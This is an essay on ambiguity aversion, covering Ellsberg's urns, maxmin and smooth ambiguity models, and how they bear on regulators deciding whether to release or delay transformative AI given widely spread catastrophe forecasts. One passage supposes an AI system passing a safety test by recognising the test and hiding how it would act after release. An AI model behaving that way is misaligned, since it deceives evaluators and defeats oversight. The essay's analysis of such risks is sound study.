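# Ambiguity aversion and collective responses to transformative AI

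## Known and unknown probabilities, and why AI outcomes belong to the second kind

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a bet with known probabilities over a comparable bet with unknown ones. Someone with this preference would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that may be bent in an unknown direction. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. It is relevant to responses to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The best and worst outcomes of such AI are easy to name, but nobody can state their odds with authority. Legislators, investors and engineers still have to make decisions about it.

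The distinction goes back to two books published in 1921. In one of them, *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight separated uncertainty that people can measure, as an insurer measures the chance of a fire from records of past fires, from uncertainty they cannot measure because each case is too unlike the others. He called the measurable kind "risk". The other kind is still known as Knightian uncertainty, though decision theorists now mostly call it ambiguity, meaning that the outcomes can be named but their probabilities are unknown or disputed.

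In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes compared two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each colour and one whose proportions were unknown. The probability of drawing white seems to be one half for both urns, but Keynes noticed that much more evidence supports this figure for the first. He was unsure how much that difference should matter to someone placing a bet.

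### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation (a US defence think tank), described a test in his 1961 paper "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms". Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but the participant does not know the mix. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball pays $1. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A whether the colour is red or black.

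This seemingly harmless caution contradicts the standard theory of rational choice. Under that theory, a person gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The sum of these products is the option's expected utility, and the person picks the option with the highest. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms appear in Ellsberg's title, showed that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency rules behaves as if they were maximizing expected utility with one definite set of probabilities, even when nobody has given them any.

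So let *r* be the probability that the participant implicitly gives to drawing red from urn B, and *b* the probability of black. Every ball is one or the other, so *r* + *b* = 1. Write u(1) for the utility of winning the dollar and u(0) for the utility of winning nothing. Preferring urn A for a bet on red means

0.5 × u(1) + 0.5 × u(0) > *r* × u(1) + (1 − *r*) × u(0),

which simplifies to (0.5 − *r*) × (u(1) − u(0)) > 0. Since a dollar is better than nothing, *r* must be below 0.5. The same steps for a bet on black put *b* below 0.5. Then *r* + *b* is less than 1, which is impossible.

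The utilities cancel out, so neither the size of the prize nor risk aversion makes a difference. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles in general, like preferring a sure 50 cents to an even chance of a dollar, but both of Ellsberg's urns are gambles for the same dollar. A person can be risk-averse and indifferent between the urns, or not risk-averse and still prefer one of them.

Another version of Ellsberg's experiment uses a single urn of 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer betting on red to betting on black, which implies that they give black a probability below 1/3. They also tend to prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which implies that they give black a probability above 1/3.

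Suspicion can produce the same choices. A participant who thinks the experimenter will somehow rig urn B against whichever colour they pick expects a less than even chance of winning either bet, so it is consistent for them to avoid that urn. Suspicion may also affect how people respond to AI, because those who know most about the systems also sell them.

### How much ambiguity, and how much dislike of it

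A prior assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as "30% red, 70% black". The set of priors contains every prior the decision maker considers possible. For urn B, it could contain one prior for each of the 101 possible mixes, from no red balls to 100.

The ambiguity premium is what someone gives up to face known probabilities instead of unknown ones. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on red from urn B and betting on red from an urn known to hold 40 red balls out of 100. If the neutral estimate for urn B is 50%, they give up ten percentage points of their chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity. In money, the premium is the difference between the most they would pay for a bet on urn A and the most they would pay for one on urn B.

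Two people can show the same ambiguity premium for different reasons. Suppose Ana believes that urn B holds between 40 and 60 red balls, Ben believes it could hold anywhere from 0 to 100, and both bet as though it held 40. Ana perceives much less ambiguity than Ben but is much more averse to it. If both then see a sample of 20 balls, half of them red, Ben has far more reason to change his bets. Similarly, governments or investors may become less worried about AI because they have seen new evidence, without becoming any less averse to ambiguity.

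Ambiguity can come from imprecision or from conflict. If ten experts agree that the probability of some disaster lies between 1% and 19%, their estimate is imprecise. If five of them say 1% and the other five say 19%, the experts are in conflict, though the midpoint is still 10%. Better data may narrow a shared range, but when experts disagree, listeners have to work out whom to believe and may think that half the panel is incompetent.

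### Why there are no agreed odds for AI

Emptying urn B and counting the balls would reveal the unknown probability. Car insurers do much the same when they count past accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which records they use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two Princeton researchers, uses car insurance as its example of a well-founded probability and explains why estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable basis. Forecasters have looked for precedents in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the central unknowns of whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

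Theory can sometimes supply a probability when there are no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as energy rises, and can estimate the energy that would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive often assume that a machine as capable as a human needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a machine.

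Estimates of AI outcomes have to rest on judgement, and judgements about timing differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters", people with a proven record in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters put the median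 at 2047.

Half a year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the update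 went in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The definitions differ, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which the median date shifted by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about the automation of labour or about AI able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A change in wording should not shift a respondent's answer this much if the respondent has one firm prior.

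### The spread of catastrophe estimates

Estimates of catastrophe come from surveys, panels, AI models and well-known individuals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 survey in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the forecasts from the panel and four AI models. The individuals' estimates come from Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

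| Who | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | Much the same | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
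| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | "Doom" | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | About 20% | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | 99.99% | Scribner |

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no probability for doom but calls it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

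These estimates are harder to compare than a table suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts name no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, the loss of human control or some other existential catastrophe. Sources can also report the same person's estimate differently. According to Scribner, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction.

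Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a chance above 10% of reaching that level within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

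The same survey shows that experts can disagree about the risk because they expect different levels of AI capability. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1% if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. The estimate rose to 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then. Two experts who agree on how dangerous a given AI would be can therefore give estimates that differ fivefold.

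At least part of this is clearly conflict between experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Imprecision is harder to find in such surveys because they ask each expert for definite figures. An expert who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 has stated a single prior and may be content with it.

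Discussion does not seem to resolve the disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a tournament that lasted several months and paid those who persuaded others. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of the experts between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds. Track records have not resolved the disagreement either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that events had settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate.

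AI forecasters have not settled the matter. They now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes how that skill decays on unusual ones as an open problem. The four models in the table give probabilities of catastrophe by 2050 that range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The Princeton essay concludes that governments should not base policy on such figures at all. It argues that without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only put a number on a feeling. Hinton has said much the same about people who estimate these probabilities: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

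The essay argues that even a forecaster's track record could not reveal a habit of overestimating rare disasters. In its example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates the probability of every event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Only about one question in a hundred is affected, and the expected loss of score on those is tiny, so chance outweighs the difference. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show who is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

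This is too strong, because it depends on a test made up mostly of everyday events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated rare events, and those forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events would happen is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A few hundred rare events are therefore enough to cast doubt on a forecaster. The harder objection is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, which resembles none of them.

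The remaining argument is about legitimacy. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts feel that it is about 10%" is a poor one. Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which the writers consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

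Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which people can hold about anything, so they reply that a decision-maker must still act as if on some number. Suppose a regulator can let a company release a powerful AI system now or make it wait. Waiting is worth 0, a release that goes well is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −24. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, releasing has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) − 24*p*, or 1 − 25*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 4%. Regulators who allow the release are therefore acting as if *p* were below 4%, and those who order a delay are acting as if it were above, whatever they think of forecasting. If the whole risk up to 2050 depended on this decision, the expert panel's 2% would favour release (+0.5) and the AI models' 6% would favour delay (−0.5).

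The essay accepts part of this. It largely agrees with Scott Alexander's defence of probabilities for one-off events, but objects that these particular probabilities lack support. It also states, however, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that this is a confident forecast on a subject where the essay accepts no forecasts, and added that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. The Bayesians seem right on this point, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a choice, and it turns out well only if the danger is small enough.

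Their argument shows that every decision has a threshold, but not that the person deciding has a single number in mind. Ellsberg's participants are the counterexample. Suppose an investor demands better than even odds to bet that AGI will exist by 2050, and also to bet that it will not. The probabilities implied by these demands add up to less than 1, as they did with the urn. No single forecast from the panel, the models or the pioneers would describe how that investor behaves, so a theory of that behavior has to use the whole set of forecasts.

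## Maxmin expected utility: judging each option by its worst plausible probability

The simplest way to decide with a whole set of forecasts is to judge each option by the forecast that makes it look worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, built a theory of choice on this idea and published the final version in 1989. They started from Ellsberg's urn B. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of balls has too little information to settle on one prior, so they consider a set of priors, work out the expected utility of a bet under each of them, and go by the lowest result. If C is the set of priors and E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f under the prior p, the value of f is

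V(f) = the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over all p in C.

The person picks the option with the highest V. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, because the person maximizes a minimum.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and C contains every mix for urn B from 40 red balls to 60. A bet on red from urn B is worth 0.4, because its worst mix has 40 red balls, and a bet on black is also worth 0.4, because its worst mix has 60. Either bet is worth 0.5 with urn A, so the person prefers urn A for both colours, as Ellsberg predicted. These preferences don't contradict each other because the person uses a different prior for each bet. If C contains only one prior, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

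The statistician Abraham Wald had already recommended worst-case reasoning in 1950 for decisions in which the prior is missing or unknown. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed exactly which rules of consistent choice someone who reasons this way follows and which they break.

### The axiom they weakened

Expected utility depends on an axiom called independence. Suppose someone prefers option f to option g, and a coin toss will decide whether they get the option they choose or a third option, h. Under this axiom, they should still choose f, whatever h is, because they would get h on tails either way.

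Suppose a person who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from urn B flips a coin to choose the colour. By independence, they should value this mixture as much as a plain bet on black. But the mixture wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn holds. With 70 red balls, for example, the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The mixture's odds are therefore known, so someone who prefers urn A to urn B should prefer it to either plain bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to independence because it ignores this kind of hedging.

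They replace it with two conditions. Under the first, certainty-independence, the axiom applies only when h is constant, meaning that its prospects are the same whichever ball comes up. A constant option does no better when another bet loses, so mixing it in provides no hedge. Under the second, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between f and g likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one alone.

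The other axioms are standard. They require that people can rank all options without cycles, that a small enough change to an option does not reverse a strict preference, and that people never prefer an option that is worse in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people satisfy all the axioms if and only if they choose as if they were applying the maxmin rule to some set of priors. Unless a person is indifferent between all options, only one closed and convex set of priors fits their choices.

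### Release or delay

The regulator from the earlier example can again let a company release a powerful AI system now or make it wait, but the payoffs are different. Release is worth 100 if it goes well and −400 if it ends in catastrophe. Delay is worth 50 for sure, though it would have a worst case too if waiting were dangerous. The regulator has three forecasts of the probability of catastrophe after release, 1%, 5% and 20%. If the probability is *p*, the expected value of release is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p*, or 100 − 500*p*.

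| Probability of catastrophe | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 50 |
| 5% | 75 | 50 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 |
| Equal-weight average | 56.7 | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 50 |

A regulator who maximizes expected utility and gives the forecasts equal weight allows the release, because its expected value is 56.7 and delay is worth 50. A maxmin regulator orders a delay, because release is worth 0 under the worst forecast. Release and delay are equally good when *p* is 10%, so the first regulator allows the release if the average forecast, here 8.7%, is below 10%, while the maxmin regulator allows it only if every forecast is.

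Some people care about ambiguity but are less cautious than the maxmin rule requires. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that they could weigh the worst case against the best, and Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci added this idea to the theory of multiple priors in 2004. In this alpha-maxmin version, the value of an option is α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest. Setting α to 1 gives the maxmin rule, and setting it to 0 counts only the best case. Release is worth α × 0 + (1 − α) × 95, which falls below 50 once α exceeds about 0.47.

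Because of that threshold, a regulator can like ambiguity by Ellsberg's test and still delay the AI system. Suppose a regulator with an α of 0.48 also faces urn B and believes that it holds between 40 and 60 red balls. A bet on red is then worth 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.52 × 0.6, or 0.504, so the regulator slightly prefers the unknown urn to the known one. They still delay the AI system because the middle of the range from 1% to 20% is 10.5%, just above the break-even point. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer may also delay. If they give the 20% forecast half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the average is 11.5%, and release is worth only 42.5.

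A decision to delay is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. Seeing how the regulator treats an option that gains from a catastrophe would help. Suppose a contract costs 10 and pays 200 if there is a catastrophe, for an expected value of 200*p* − 10. The expected-utility maximizer who delays because *p* averages 11.5% values the contract at +13 and takes it. The maxmin regulator values it at −8, because the worst case for the contract is that *p* is only 1%. The maxmin regulator therefore uses 20% to judge the release and 1% to judge the contract, which nobody with a single prior would do.

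### Who chooses the set of priors?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities that explains a person's choices from the choices themselves, much as an economist infers how much people value clean air from what they pay to live near a park. This works as a description, but a regulator who wants advice has not yet made the choices, so someone has to specify which forecasts belong in the set.

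The maxmin rule gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the list. If 99 forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 20%, the average is about 1.2%, which makes release worth 94. Under the rule, release is worth 0, the same as if all 100 had put the probability at 20%. An opponent needs only one forecast above 10% on the list to block the release, while the company needs to remove every such forecast to go ahead. If the list includes Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, release is worth about −400.

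One response is to admit only forecasts that fit the evidence. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, treat this as a minimum requirement of rational belief. Their example is someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless and never changes their mind. This person breaks none of Savage's axioms but is still irrational. The requirement rules out many opinions about smoking but few about AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence for a forecast to contradict.

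Another response is that the set need not contain every forecast a regulator has heard. The theorem derives the set from choices, so a regulator could know of the 20% forecast and still choose as if the set ended at 8%. Release is then worth at least 60 and goes ahead, despite the one extreme estimate. But this makes the set depend partly on the regulator's temperament, so a survey of experts cannot determine it. The smooth ambiguity model handles the problem by weighting the priors instead of taking the minimum.

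The maxmin rule has the advantage of requiring less knowledge than expected utility. A maxmin regulator only needs to know whether they can rule out every probability above 10%, not whether the probability is 12% or 30%.

### How new information reverses the choice

The rule runs into trouble when people learn something between making a plan and carrying it out. Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones again provides an example. Someone draws a ball, and a bettor who follows the maxmin rule chooses between a bet that pays 1 if it is black or yellow and a bet that pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The bettor treats every mix, from no black balls to 60, as plausible.

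Black and yellow balls add up to 60 whatever the mix, so "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The bettor therefore prefers "black or yellow".

Now someone looks at the ball and announces that it is not yellow. The bets are now bets on black and on red, and the bettor updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the urn holds *k* black balls, the probability that the ball is red is now 30/(30 + *k*), which ranges from 1 if there are no black balls to 1/3 if there are 60. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

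| Bet | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The bettor now prefers "red or yellow". Before the announcement, having fewer black balls didn't hurt the bet on "black or yellow", because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once the ball cannot be yellow, fewer black balls means a lower chance of winning. If the announcement had been "yellow", both bets would have won. So the bettor knows in advance that no announcement will leave them still preferring "black or yellow".

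A bettor who does not foresee this can end up worse off for certain. Suppose they can either take "red or yellow" at once, or pay a cent to hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet. They pay the cent, planning to choose "black or yellow". If the ball is not yellow, they switch to red, and if it is yellow, both bets win. They end up with "red or yellow" minus a cent, when they could have had the same bet for free.

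A bettor who does foresee this will refuse to hear the announcement. Without it, they choose "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 of the prize. If they hear it, they know they will end up with "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3. They would give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid hearing it.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, used cases like these to attack the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They adopted Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone has explained its implications. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to see where their preferences led.

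Their main example involves a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. A bettor will win 10 for naming the right colour, red or black, and nothing if the ball is yellow. They can first pay 3 for an extra that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, name a colour. Without the extra, the best plan is to name red, which is worth 10/3. With it, the best plan is to name black, which is worth 20/3 − 3, or 11/3, so they buy it. If they stick to the plan and the ball is not yellow, they name black, whereas they would have named red if they had not bought the extra. Yet by then the 3 is gone whichever colour they name, and the extra can no longer pay anything.

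Sticking to the plan also requires people to change their beliefs in odd ways. *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) proposed rules for updating that keep people to their original plans. In the sunk-cost example, the bettor has to drop every mix with fewer than 15 black balls, because those mixes would make them switch to red. The news that the ball is not yellow gives them no reason to rule those mixes out, and a bettor who did not buy the extra would keep all the mixes after hearing the same news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts, so they do not think economists should call these sets of priors beliefs.

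They explain Ellsberg's choices by habit. In everyday life, people who offer bets can often influence the odds or know more than the people who accept them, as with horse races and used cars. It is therefore sensible to turn down bets with unknown odds, and people carry this habit into laboratories where nobody can rig the urn. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy with lotteries whose prizes are tickets in further lotteries. Of the participants who combined the probabilities correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who combined them incorrectly were averse to it. This fits the view that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, though a general dislike of complicated gambles could also explain both results.

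Regulators who rely on an AI company's account of its own system are like used-car buyers, who know less than the seller, so caution is a sound strategy for them even if they have no preference for known odds. This argument doesn't support caution when the company knows as little as the regulators do.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepted the examples but not the embarrassment. There are three things that a theorist would like to have:

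- complete freedom to describe attitudes to ambiguity;
- consequentialism, which means that people consider only what can still happen;
- dynamic consistency, which means that people carry out the plans they made.

A theory can fully satisfy any two of these properties, but not all three. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency and assume that people foresee their own changes of mind.

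He also denies that the bettor who refuses to listen dislikes information. If they could sign a binding order before the announcement, the announcement could never hurt them, because they could always sign an order that ignores it. They dislike having to choose later, when their preferences will be different. He gives an example in which information would be useful. Without an announcement, the only bets on offer are "red or yellow", worth 1/3, and black alone, worth 0. An announcement would let the bettor name yellow if the ball is yellow and black if it is not, which amounts to "black or yellow" and is worth 2/3. But they know that they would name red if the ball were not yellow, so the announcement adds nothing, because the loss from being unable to commit exactly cancels the gain from knowing more.

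Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this with a smoker who throws away their cigarettes. The smoker cannot argue a craving away, they say, but people can change how they think about probabilities. Siniscalchi answers that anyone who still has these preferences after reflection has passed the test, and that the critics are only expressing their own taste. This seems right for a private bettor but is less convincing for a regulator, who has to explain to the public why they turned down free evidence and cannot just say they prefer it that way.

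Gilboa and colleagues defended ambiguity aversion by questioning whether it is rational to settle on a single probability without evidence for it. They asked how likely it is that all "cydophines" are "abordites", two words they made up. Someone who does not know whether the words refer to enzymes or to grammar can pick any number without breaking Savage's axioms, but it would be strange to call that number rational. They also described an official deciding whether babies should get a vaccine that prevents some deaths and may cause others, with no reliable probabilities for either. The official would have to face bereaved parents after either decision, and an arbitrary prior would be a poor justification to give them.

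Gilboa and colleagues conclude that in such cases no decision is perfectly rational. A person may be unable to satisfy Savage's axioms while also having good reasons for their beliefs, and then has to compromise. They describe two accepted ways of doing so, which are to judge by the worst case and to keep to a default unless there is a good reason to leave it.

For the AI regulator, the two rules can lead to different results. Release is better than delay if the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 5%, but worse if it is 20%. A regulator who requires all the forecasts to agree therefore cannot rank the options, and the legal default determines the outcome. The system is released if companies may release systems until someone stops them, but not if they need a licence first. A regulator who judges each option by its worst case orders a delay under either law.

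This defence is strong against anyone who insists on a single probability of AI catastrophe. But it does not address the complaint about refusing information, because a person can have good reasons for using several priors and still change their mind as the bettor does.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, had already shown how to prevent such changes of mind by restricting the set of priors. They split each prior into the probability of an announcement and the probabilities that would follow from it. A set is "rectangular" if it contains every prior formed by combining one prior's announcement probability with another's later probabilities. They proved that maxmin decision makers are dynamically consistent if and only if their sets are rectangular and they update each prior by Bayes' rule.

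The bettor's set is not rectangular. If the urn has 60 black balls and no yellow ones, the announcement is certain to be "not yellow". If it has no black balls, a ball that is not yellow is certain to be red. A rectangular set would have to include the combination of the two, a prior under which the ball is certain to be red, though the bettor knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. With that prior in the set, "black or yellow" has a worst case of 0 from the start. The bettor then prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement, which is consistent but is no longer Ellsberg's choice.

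Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in their version of the urn, and think that consistency is more natural when uncertainty comes in steps, as with a quantity that goes up or down each period with an ambiguous probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that whether a set is rectangular depends on which announcement the bettor expects. The original set would be rectangular if the bettor were going to learn whether the ball was red. They argue that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever people happen to learn.

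Later work has not settled the question. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption, people who value each period's options by working back from the next must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, this means that adding the same sure gain to every outcome does not change how cautious they are. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better definition removes its conflict with ambiguity aversion.

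### Pausing in order to reconsider

Like the bettor, a regulator who pauses a release and promises to reconsider must make a plan before more information arrives. Whether this causes trouble depends on what the regulator expects to learn.

Suppose the regulator can use the pause to run a free test before deciding. Nine in ten of the systems that would cause a catastrophe fail it, and nine in ten of the safe ones pass. The regulator plans to release the system if it passes and keep delaying if it fails.

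| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Delay | Test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 50 | 94.1 |
| 5% | 75 | 50 | 90.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 | 77 |
| Minimum | 0 | 50 | 77 |

The test raises the worst case from 50 to 77, so a maxmin regulator wants it. The regulator also carries out the plan after seeing the result. If the system passes, the highest probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 2.7%, and release is worth at least 86.5. If it fails, the highest probability rises to 69%, and the regulator delays. The regulator therefore has no reason to avoid information here.

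A problem arises when people disagree about what a test result means. Suppose the regulator is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 8%, so release is worth 60 and beats delay. They know that the system has an even chance of passing a certain test, but not whether passing is a good sign. A system may pass because it is safe, or because it has recognised the test and is hiding how it would behave after release. At one extreme, all the danger is in systems that fail, so the probability of catastrophe is 16% after a fail and 0 after a pass. At the other extreme, it is 0 after a fail and 16% after a pass. The worst case is therefore 16% after either result, which makes release worth 20, so the regulator delays.

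So a regulator who would release the system without the test will delay it after the test, whatever the result. A regulator who foresees this is better off not running the test, since 60 is more than 50. A Bayesian who thinks the two extremes equally likely would still put the probability at 8% after either result and allow the release.

Each way of handling the reversal implies a different policy for this regulator. If they follow Siniscalchi, they either skip the test or commit in advance to releasing the system, in which case the test serves no purpose. If they follow Hanany and Klibanoff, they run the test and then ignore any reading of the result that would make them delay. If their set of probabilities is rectangular, as Epstein and Schneider require, it combines the worst reading of a pass with the worst reading of a fail. The probability of catastrophe can then be as high as 16% before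 the test, twice the figure they were sure of, so they delay without waiting for the test.

None of these is attractive, and it would be better for the regulator, the company and its critics to agree on what the results mean before anyone sees them. If they cannot, a maxmin regulator may sincerely promise to reconsider and then keep delaying whether the results are good or bad. The company could not tell this regulator from one that never meant to allow the release.

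## The smooth ambiguity model: how much caution, and at what price

Under the maxmin rule, the regulator with forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20% decides as though the first two did not exist. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule under which every forecast counts and the degree of caution can vary. The decision maker works out an option's expected utility under each prior, puts each result through a function φ (phi), and averages the results. If the priors have weights μ₁, μ₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and E₁[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f under the first prior, the value of f is

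V(f) = μ₁ × φ(E₁[u(f)]) + μ₂ × φ(E₂[u(f)]) + …

The utility function u describes the person's attitude to risk, as in ordinary expected utility. The weights μ describe their beliefs about which prior is right. Economists call them second-order weights because they are probabilities of probabilities. The function φ describes the person's attitude to ambiguity.

If φ is a straight line, only the average of the expected utilities matters, and the person behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who has merged the priors into one. For the regulator, that single prior is the average forecast of 8.7%. If φ is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as it rises, a fall in expected utility lowers φ by more than an equal rise increases it. The person then prefers an option with an expected utility of 50 under every prior to one with 40 under half of them and 60 under the rest. A convex φ reverses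 this preference and describes someone who likes ambiguity.

The smooth model therefore describes Ana and Ben differently, since they bet alike on urn B for different reasons. Ana puts weight on a narrow range of mixes and has a sharply curved φ, while Ben puts weight on a wide range and has a flatter φ. Under the maxmin rule, their choices would imply the same set of priors.

### Release or delay when every forecast counts

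Suppose the regulator gives the three forecasts equal weight and φ(x) = −exp(−*a*x), where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Release has an expected utility of 95, 75 or 0, depending on the forecast. With *a* = 0.01, exp(−*a*x) is 0.387, 0.472 and 1, which average 0.620. Release is therefore worth the same to the regulator as a sure payoff of −ln(0.620)/0.01, or about 47.9. Delay is worth 50, so the regulator delays.

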